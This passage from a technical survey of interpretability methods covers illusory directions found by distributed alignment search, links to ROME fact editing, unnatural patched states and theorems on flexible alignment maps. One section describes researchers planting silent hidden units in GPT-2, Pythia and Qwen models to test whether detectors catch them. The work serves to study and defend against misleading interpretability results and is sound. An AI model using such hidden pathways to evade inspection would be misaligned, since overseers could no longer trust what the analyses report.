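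The two groups agree on where the position signal is in GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues traced it by running DAS at seven places in each layer. Accuracy was about 11 per cent in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48 per cent in the output of that layer's attention and 69 per cent in the residual stream leaving it. Accuracy was zero at the inputs and outputs of the MLPs in every layer.

### Why MLP layers are vulnerable

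An MLP in GPT-2 Small expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden numbers, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that reduces it back to 768 numbers. This matrix can pass on at most 768 independent directions, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions, or three quarters of the space, have no effect on the MLP's output.

The null space is therefore large enough to contain a disconnected direction that varies with the feature. If the residual stream carries the feature, so does the input to the non-linear function, and Makelov and colleagues found that enough of the feature remains in the null space for such a direction to exist. They compared the geometry of activations before the non-linear function with the geometry of their null-space part after it. The relationship was close to linear in every layer except the first (r²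 of about 0.8 or more).

A suitable dormant direction almost always exists too. The output matrix can write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one that later heads read, so the hidden layer has a direction that would produce that output, even if the MLP never uses it.

The third ingredient is a path around the layer. The residual stream carries the original signal past the MLP, just as h₃ keeps the old input in the toy network, while the swap sends a competing signal through the MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect an illusory direction in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They demonstrated such directions in only two settings, but Wu and colleagues agree that these directions will be common.

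The residual stream is less vulnerable because it's a bottleneck. Everything that earlier components have written at a token position passes through it, so none of their output at that position can bypass the swap.

### Changing one fact

The other setting was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model knew, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP's hidden activation at the last token of the subject, so that swapping along it would make the model give the other fact's answer. The learned directions very often did this, so counting changed answers would not have ruled them out. But the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part of each direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

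The geometry also matched the toy network. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the direction and only 0.4 with the row-space part.

Wu and colleagues reject the design of this experiment because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction therefore only had to fit an algorithm that always returns the source's answer. Many directions could do that, so success is weak evidence about how the model stores locations in general. A meaningful search would train on many facts and test on others.

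This objection is sound. Makelov and colleagues write in the ICLR version of their paper that the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. In the Mary and John task, DAS trained on only two names also did much better on its training sentences than on others. But overfitting can't explain the direction in layer 8, which worked on new names and a new template.

Fitting one pair of facts is also the right design for a different question, which is why some methods of editing a model succeed. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, changes one fact by altering an MLP's output matrix W. It adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector p and a row vector qᵀ:

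W′ = W + pqᵀ.

For a hidden activation h, ROME's edit adds (q·h)p to the MLP's output, where q is chosen to respond to the subject and p to lead to the new answer.

Swapping along a direction v does nearly the same thing. If b and s are the hidden activations for the base and source subjects, the swap adds ((s − b)·v)Wv to the MLP's output. We can get the same output at that token from a rank-one edit with

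p = ((s − b)·v)Wv and q·b = 1.

The edit applies at every token, not just the subject's, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

They also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits with interventions along a single direction. The approximations closely matched the edits in layers 20 to 35. They scored success by how much an intervention raised the probability of the new answer, and every score fell below 0.001 when they removed the null-space part of the direction. The approximations therefore depended almost entirely on differences that the unedited matrix ignores.

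This may explain why, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023, edits to a layer can succeed even when causal tracing indicates that the layer doesn't store the fact. If most MLPs along the way contain a suitable dormant direction, an edit can use it to insert a new answer regardless of where the old one came from. Makelov and colleagues don't consider the edit itself illusory, since its purpose is to change the model. But a successful edit isn't evidence that the layer stored the fact, so successful edits in the middle MLPs don't support Meng and colleagues' proposal that those MLPs recall facts.

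### Illusion or latent structure

Both sides accept that these swaps change the output, that such directions are common in MLPs, and that DAS found a meaningful position direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They disagree about whether a pathway that is active only during an intervention belongs in an explanation of the network.

Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure". How a network would respond to an unusual state is a fact about the network, and a method for studying its causal structure should be able to reveal it. Makelov and colleagues want to know how the model arrives at its answers on ordinary sentences. They admit they have no definition of a true explanation, and they consider an alternative in which the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position but cancel each other out. Swapping the whole MLP would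 then have no effect, while swapping one subspace would stop them from cancelling. This corresponds to describing the toy network as x − x + x.

They have two main reasons for thinking this unlikely in GPT-2 Small. First, strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, but on this account they would have to occur in every MLP between two communicating components. Second, the effect persists with random weights, and training can't have adjusted those to cancel anything. The second reason seems strong if the question is what GPT-2 Small learned to do. It doesn't refute the reply's broader claim, because an MLP with random weights also has a causal structure, and the swap reveals part of it.

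The dispute leads to several practical checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and confirming the result with evidence other than the swap's effect on the output. In GPT-2 Small, the best such evidence came from finding which components write to the direction and which read it without any intervention. Wu and colleagues' objections imply that one should also train on many examples, test on others, and report how often the answer changes alongside any continuous measure. For MLPs, splitting the direction can help if the parts are rescaled. In any layer, swapping the whole activation at the same place provides a comparison that takes little compute.

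### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) turns that last comparison into a general theory. It proves that, for small changes, if we divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

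Suppose the source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the output responds equally to both coordinates, at the rate (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.21, and swapping along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. If the output instead responds only to the second coordinate, at the rate (0, 1), swapping the whole activation does nothing, but swapping along the new halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. This is the purest form of the illusion, in which the first coordinate is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, meaning it has the same value in both activations.

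If θ is the angle between the change in the activation and the direction in which the output rises fastest, the strongest single direction has

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole activation. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, θ is about 72 degrees, which gives a factor of 2.1. A search that only maximised the effect would therefore go past (1, 1, 0)/√2 to a direction that turns an input of 1 into an output of about 9.3 when the source is 5.

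The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as the whole state, so comparing the sizes of the two effects can't reveal the illusion. In GPT-2 Small, the residual-stream direction that both sides consider meaningful has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7 per cent versus 123.6 per cent). *Whose Effect Is It?* acknowledges both cases. Its comparison measures how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but can't determine whether a direction is the one that carries the variable.

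The paper attributes most of the excess to how DAS is trained. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a swap makes the predicted answer more probable, even after the swap has matched the effect of swapping the whole activation. The paper tested this explanation in fourteen language models, at the last state before the output. Training DAS to match the effect of swapping the whole state, instead of maximising the answer's probability, brought the two effects close together.

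This changes how we should read DAS's high scores on *CausalGym*. In the published results, DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, and its median score was between two and three times as high, depending on model size. The paper's rebuilt versions of the benchmark's maps for six models show that this lead came from DAS having a larger effect than the whole-activation swap at the same places, so it isn't evidence that DAS had found better places.

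In those six models, *Whose Effect Is It?* also looked for places where swapping the whole activation had no clear effect in the expected direction, either alone or together with one other region of the sentence. It found 4,630 such places across all its tasks, and a DAS direction had a significant effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small. Holding the attention patterns fixed removed about three quarters of the total effect, so the unused routes mainly ran through changes in where later heads attended. The problem can therefore also occur outside MLPs. Searching in the residual stream doesn't always avoid it, at least when the search covers only one position, because later heads can still read the original signal from other positions.

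The paper recommends reporting the learned direction's effect as a ratio to the effect of the whole activation, then repeating the swap with attention fixed. In a film review processed by the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS found a direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 whose effect was 8.5 times that of the whole activation. Fixing attention removed 89 per cent of the direction's effect. The paper leaves open whether such an effect is an illusion or latent structure.

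Other recent work mostly treats the illusion as a known risk. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) cites it as an example of a measurement that can seem to reveal a mechanism that isn't there. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice to patch only the residual stream, and chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible rather than those with the largest effect. It argues that this choice avoids illusory directions. The toy network shows why this could help. Because h₁ and h₃ always hold the same number, a division into independent parts must put them in the same part, along (1, 0, 1). Swapping along that direction replaces the whole state and leaves h₂ at zero. In a language model the subspaces are only approximately independent, so the protection is imperfect.

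*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies swaps that put a network into states it wouldn't otherwise reach. It includes a form of DAS that sets aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

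## Patched states the network never produces by itself

In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the swap set the dormant unit to 2, although every input leaves it at 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han, Tartaglini and Potts, studies this problem in general. Even when ordinary inputs produce both activations in a swap, the combination may be one that no input produces. Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do with the new state and on what the researcher wants to conclude.

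### Why the combination can be new

Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is at distance

√(r² + r²) = r√2

from the centre, about 41 per cent too far out. Each coordinate has a perfectly ordinary value, and only the pair is new. Rotating the axes first, as DAS does, can't prevent this because a disc looks the same from every angle.

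Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations is guaranteed to produce another natural activation only if every combination of natural coordinate values is itself natural. For this to hold when the natural activations form a convex shape, the shape must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

Sometimes a swap gives the algorithm's variables a combination of values that is impossible. One algorithm in the Alpaca price study records whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. If the base price is too high and the source price is too low, copying the first variable from source to base gives a price below the lower bound and above the upper one. No prompt can describe such a price, so a swap that followed the algorithm perfectly would still create an unnatural state.

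Swapping a component's whole activation avoids the problem at that component, but later layers still receive a mixture because the residual stream carries signals from the base input past that component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) isolate the part of a swap's effect that depends on this mixture, which they call the interaction, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The size of the interaction is at most the product of how much the component changes between the two inputs, how much the signals that bypass it change, and how sharply the output's response curves.

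Similar prompts should therefore give cleaner results. Without interaction, restoring a component and corrupting it would have the same measured effect, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads by each effect. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 for verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, and at 0.919 for the Mary and John task when the prompts exchanged the two names. The correlation fell to 0.509 when the prompts for that task were less similar.

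### Measuring the departure

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 reconstructed activations from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones.
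- For Boundless DAS, the version that learns the size of the subspace, they took 1,000 patched activations from the setting of the Alpaca study.

Their main measure is the earth mover's distance (EMD). For two equally large sets of activations, it pairs each natural activation h with a patched one ĥ so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible:

EMD = minimum over pairings of (1/N) Σ ‖h − ĥ‖.

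If the natural values are 0 and 2 and the patched values are 1 and 3, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Each pair is 1 apart, so the earth mover's distance (EMD) is 1. Two samples of natural activations also differ somewhat, so the baseline is the distance between natural activations and the natural states that the patched ones are meant to imitate. All three interventions shifted activations away from the natural distribution.

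Steering, which adds a fixed vector to push a model towards some behaviour, can move activations much further from those the network produces by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a steering vector length of 210.80 in a Qwen model, where the median natural change in the activation was 2.74, and 20.22 in a Llama model, where it was 0.78. The vectors were about 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and shrinking them to natural size left almost no effect. In Qwen, a full-length vector for the wrong task worked at least as well as the right one (0.665 against 0.544), which suggests that the vector's length mattered more than its content.

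The direction in which an activation is changed also matters when natural activations lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving activations in a straight line from one weekday to another made the model's answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, while moving them along the curve took the answer through the days in order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also got predictions closer to the intended ones by following the curve.

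### Departures that later layers ignore

An unnatural state is harmless if the rest of the network processes it like a natural one. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) maps (1, 1) to (0, 0), so adding (1, 1) to an activation doesn't change the matrix's output, however unusual the new activation is. The addition does change the individual products of weights and activation entries, but these changes cancel in each sum. The addition may therefore undermine a claim about the products, even though it is harmless to a claim about the sums.

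Whether such a patched state is a problem therefore depends on the claim being made. A swap that works through an unused route can support the claim that the network contains a pathway for computing something, but not that the network normally uses that pathway. Wu and colleagues disagreed with Makelov and colleagues over this distinction.

### A unit that only the patch switches on

Grant and colleagues use the term hidden pathway for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour after an intervention. They illustrate it with a network that has four inputs and three ReLU units. A ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

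unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. Mean-difference patching therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to turn B into A.

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
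|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes both decisions to A, which is a perfect result if we look only at the output. But the first decision changes through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. In the second case, the units take exactly the values they have on a natural A input. Both patched activations are equally far from the nearest natural one (about 0.87), so we can't use distance to identify which decision changed through unit 3.

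Grant and colleagues also project the first patched activation onto the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 becomes inactive and the score drops to 0, which they take as confirmation that the change of decision depended on the unnatural part. But the projected point is the average of class A, and the network doesn't classify it as A either. Averages of natural activations aren't always natural, which is a weakness of using them to choose where to project patched states.

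### Harmless in one context, harmful in another

A hidden pathway may also have effects that a test in one context doesn't reveal. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number v that comes from the context. The new scores are

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + v − 1.

For the first patched input, unit 3 is 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. A ties with B, and the paper counts the tie as A. The patch appears to work as long as v is below 0.75, but above that the answer becomes C. On natural inputs, unit 3 contributes nothing, so C can win only when v exceeds 1.25. At v = 1, for example, the patched network answers C, which it would not do on any natural input.

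Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting which units a patch newly activates, projecting patched states back towards natural ones, and checking whether irrelevant changes to the context flip the output. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, follows part of this advice. It reports the size of its displacements as well as their effect on the output, because unchanged behaviour can't rule out a dormant effect. For displacements beyond the natural range, it interprets only the order of the results, not their size.

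### Pulling patched states back

The usual DAS loss rewards the right output, wherever the patched activation ends up. Grant and colleagues add a second target, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, adapted from earlier work by Grant. It works as follows:

1. Use the high-level causal model to work out which values its variables should have after the swap.
2. Find natural activations with those values and average them.
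3. Within each variable's subspace, penalise the distance between the patched activation and this average.

If ẑ is the patched activation's part in the subspace and z is the average's part, the loss for one variable is

½‖ẑ − z‖² − ½cos(ẑ, z),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The total loss is the DAS loss plus ε times the sum over the variables, so ε sets how strongly the search favours natural states.

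The test used synthetic activations with two meaningful features, one taking the values −1 and 1, the other the integers 0 to 4. Each of the ten combinations was a class, and a small network learned to identify the class despite added noise. Suppose the base is (−1, 4), the source is (1, 0), and the swap copies the second feature from the source into the base. The result should be (−1, 0), so the CL loss pulls the patched state towards the average natural activation of that class.

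Training on the output alone gave an EMD of 0.043 along the two features and an IIA of 98.1 per cent. Training on the CL loss alone gave 0.024 and 97.7 per cent. The CL loss therefore made patched states much more natural while barely reducing accuracy, so the difference would be hard to detect from IIA alone.

Grant and colleagues tested alignments on new data by splitting some of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, training an alignment on one group and testing it on the other. Alignments trained with the CL loss did better. In a regression over 30 alignments, IIA fell by about 0.34 points for each 0.01 increase in EMD, and EMD accounted for 73 per cent of the variance. But the regression pooled alignments trained with different losses, so it doesn't show that distance itself caused the failures.

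The CL loss also reduced the distance for Boundless DAS on the price task. Few prompts in that dataset had the required combination of values, so the researchers had to generate a matching prompt for each swap. They can't do this for a combination that no prompt could have, such as a price both below the lower bound and above the upper bound.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Any departure that later layers don't ignore could be harmful, so a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. For example, both natural A activations in their ReLU network bring unit 3 exactly to its threshold, so lowering h₃ by just 0.01 switches it on.

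### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance reveals hidden pathways by building some into GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts. After a successful swap, the researchers switch the planted units off. If the answer flips back, the swap had worked through the wrong mechanism.

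Liu and Chen used a verb agreement task and a pronoun task in which "The king from Paris said that" should lead to "he". They scored each measure by how often it ranked a swap that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above one that succeeded through the right mechanism, where 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the misleading swaps tended to be *closer* to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in the activation can be enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

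DAS sought out the planted pathways. These results are for the simplest version, in which the planted units are new and write directly to the output:

| Model | Pronouns: successful swaps | Mainly through planted units | Agreement: successful swaps | Mainly through planted units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 91% | 90% | 67% | 1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78% | 81% | 74% | 17% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 85% | 97% | 69% | 47% |
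| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 99% | 38% | 64% |

The second and fourth columns are shares of the successful swaps. GPT-2 Small has a strong signal of its own for verb agreement, and DAS mostly used it. On GPT-2's pronoun task, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successful swaps that ran through the planted units from nearly 100 per cent to under 5, while 87 to 89 per cent of swaps still succeeded. The penalty failed when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the subspace that carries the real signal, and at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still ran through the planted units.

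Their own detector forces every neuron downstream of the swap back into the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the score was between 0.82 and 1.00. The high scores are partly by design, because forcing a new, normally silent unit back into range switches it off.

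The harder test spread the planted signal over 128 existing neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, though the combination could still be unnatural, as with the disc. The detector's score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting the later activity onto nearby natural activations raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it stayed at chance on Qwen's pronoun task.

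Liu and Chen also ran the detector on the unmodified models, because planted pathways can't be used to estimate how common natural ones are. At most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps by standard methods, including ordinary DAS, depended on out-of-range activity for an effect larger than a typical natural margin. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B with DAS barred from the most obvious directions, where 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement crossed that threshold, all at the final token. These 49 are only candidates, because later layers may compensate for the detector's restrictions and distort its estimate. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that kept every neuron within range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence only against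 pathways that drive neurons out of range.

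## When the alignment map can fit any algorithm

DAS searches only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function as the alignment map. A more flexible map could isolate variables that a network encodes non-linearly, which a rotation can't do. But Sutter and colleagues proved that allowing any invertible function makes the test meaningless because, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of every network that solves the task.

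### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers swaps that copy in values from runs on real inputs, as DAS does. It makes five assumptions:

1. We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the network give it.
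4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption, which sounds the most demanding, holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activation. The third assumption can fail in language models because the output layer may be unable to rank some words first, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

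### A map that works like a lookup table

The AND network from the section on DAS illustrates the idea of the proof. It has two hidden units and outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above zero. We number its inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and we choose a map that gives the hidden state for input n the new coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second is unassigned.

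If the base is input 3 and the source is input 1, the swap produces (1, 3). This pair identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what any algorithm would predict. No single input produces (1, 3), so the map can turn it back into any hidden state that isn't already assigned to another pair, including one that leads to the predicted answer.

Suppose the algorithm stores the first input and then checks whether both inputs are 1. Copying the first input from (0, 0) into (1, 0) gives two zeros, so the prediction is "false". The map can send (1, 3) to the hidden state (1, 0), where the output is −0.8. A second algorithm stores whether the two inputs match, and returns "true" if they match and the first input is 1. The inputs in (0, 0) match, and the first input of (1, 0) is still 1, so copying the stored value from (0, 0) into (1, 0) gives "true". For this algorithm, the map can send (1,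 3) to (2, 1), where the output is 1.2. If we map the other 11 mixed pairs the same way, either algorithm gets an IIA of 100 per cent on the same network.

The full proof repeats this at each layer and allows an infinite list of inputs. A small enough change to an activation leaves the answer the same, so each answer has uncountably many hidden states that produce it. Inputs and swaps use only countably many of these, so there are always unused ones left.

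The network only has to provide a distinct activation for each input and some way to produce each answer. The alignment map supplies the rest. No input produces the mixed states in this construction, but each one can lie as close as we like to a natural state that gives the right answer, so measuring the distance to natural activations wouldn't reveal the map's role.

### Learning such maps in practice

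A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that gradient descent can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best groups to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, which splits the activation into two halves, a and b, and computes

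a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. We can always undo this by subtracting G(a′) from b′ to get b, then F(b) from a′ to get a. The map therefore stays invertible however complicated F and G are, and stacking more of these layers makes it more flexible.

On hierarchical equality, the task from the original DAS study, linear alignment maps again did well in early layers and much worse in later ones. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, alignment was nearly perfect at every layer of the model, both for the algorithm with two equality relations and for the one with only the left relation. The apparent location of the relations therefore depended on assuming that the model encodes them linearly.

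The third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50 per cent with every map, although the theorem suggests a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, the map scored below 55 per cent even on those swaps, but when trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99 per cent on them, so it could memorise a small set. The trained network had also moved inputs with the same two equality relations closer together. In its last layer, the closest pair of states that shared both relations was about 45 times closer than the closest pair that didn't, compared with about twice as close in the raw inputs. To succeed, a map would have to separate states that the network had almost merged. The failures of a map of limited size may therefore still be informative.

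More worryingly, the most complex map achieved an IIA above 80 per cent in the first layer of a randomly initialised network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Memorisation can't explain this, since the test swaps used newly drawn random vectors. The map had presumably learned to compare the objects itself, using the information about them that random weights preserve.

### The Mary and John task in untrained models

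Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the indirect object task. Their algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second of the two names, then outputs the other name. They searched half the dimensions of the activation, training on a million swaps.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. It did slightly worse on the small models after training than before.

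In the 410-million-parameter model, the complexity of the map mattered most early in training:

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| reversible network, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| reversible network, 4 layers | mostly nearly perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only after some training |
| linear | close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

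The model itself began to solve the task only at about step 3,000. The researchers repeated the experiment on five other training runs of this model. In one of them, the model had learned the task but the researchers couldn't align it, possibly because they hadn't tuned the search.

A network that can't do a task can still score perfectly on swaps. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the network solves the task, but its proof uses that assumption only for runs in which the swap changes nothing. In those runs, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. When the base and source differ, the map can send the mixed state anywhere. IIA can therefore be higher than the network's own accuracy, which is a warning sign that is easy to check for.

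### Does testing on new inputs solve the problem?

The lookup table in the proof is an extreme form of overfitting. It needs an entry for every pair of inputs, and the theorem doesn't imply that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. An obvious remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data.

In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sets used the same names but shared no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with different names in each set. None of the maps they tried could align the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained models had apparently depended on names seen in training, so the stricter split restored the difference between the trained and untrained models.

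This remedy has limits. The untrained equality networks scored over 80 per cent on objects that were not used to train the map. Even when a network has learned the task, testing on new inputs may not show which algorithm it uses.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with a task that has two natural solutions. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does. One algorithm checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether either outer pair does. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer, by including swaps in its training, and another network to use the second algorithm.

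With linear maps, the right algorithm scored perfectly in that layer in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. With the non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared, again on new objects. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the untrained networks, because we know which algorithm each network was using. Once a network has computed which pairs match, a flexible map can combine those results into the variables of either algorithm.

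### The old argument about probes

Researchers had already had much the same debate about how flexible a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks. Others proposed reporting a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, measuring how compactly the probe can describe the labels, or finding properties without labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the debate.

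A flexible alignment map can compute a variable itself, just as a flexible probe can, so interventions don't avoid this problem even though they test how the network responds. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss what the network encodes non-linearly, but without linearity we have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. This also makes it hard to interpret the gains from non-linear versions of DAS in the BlackboxNLP competition.

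The Pythia results make linear maps look like the better choice, since their scores rose with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they see no alternative to weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

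### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

The theorem resembles an argument that Hilary Putnam and John Searle made decades ago. They argued that, on simple definitions of computation, it is trivial to say that a physical object runs a program, because we can always label its successive states as the program's steps. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the theorem is a stronger form of the old argument, because causal abstraction already includes a requirement like Chalmers's.

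They give a simple example of how a permissive map can mislead. A circuit for hierarchical equality has two internal variables. D₁ records whether the left pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. The circuit never separately computes whether the right pair matches, but we can recover this from its variables, because the right pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Under a map that uses this fact, the circuit implements the usual algorithm, which has one variable for whether each pair matches.

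However, an intervention now requires a much bigger change than overwriting a value. To set the algorithm's left relation to "same", we have to fix D₁ at "same" and also change D₂ so that it depends only on the right pair.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the circuit implements the algorithm. We can use the map to control the circuit and to correctly predict the result of every intervention the algorithm describes. But Geiger and colleagues say a claim of this kind can be true without explaining much. Sutter and colleagues mention a related point by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), who argue that whether the subspace-patching illusion is really an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

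On this view, a good explanation should predict what a system will do in untested situations. If we explain a child's success at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by saying that the child uses the usual algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. For language models, Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in another currency. A contrived map is unlikely to help with such predictions, because it was built around known inputs rather than how the network treats new ones.

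This test is more demanding than the one the two rival algorithms had to pass, which only used new objects drawn from the same distribution. It seems the right standard for claims about how a network works, though it gives no way to know in advance which maps will meet it. Geiger and colleagues expect that to vary with the kind of system and task. Their suggestion that the maps are strikingly hard to learn is less convincing. That was true for the identity of the first object, but reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for most of the other algorithms.

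### Networks that need a non-linear map

The simplest response to the dilemma would be to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence for non-linear concepts, including the circle that language models use for days of the week. But a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, and DAS can swap a plane, so whether the circle counts as linear depends on whether the term covers features that need more than one dimension. Some representations that appeared non-linear have also turned out to be linear. For example, one study found a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, and a later study found a linear one.

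Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single hidden state, are a clearer exception. Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The hidden state is a sum of vectors, an arrangement the researchers call an "onion" representation. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, each vector's direction stores which symbol it represents, and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position.

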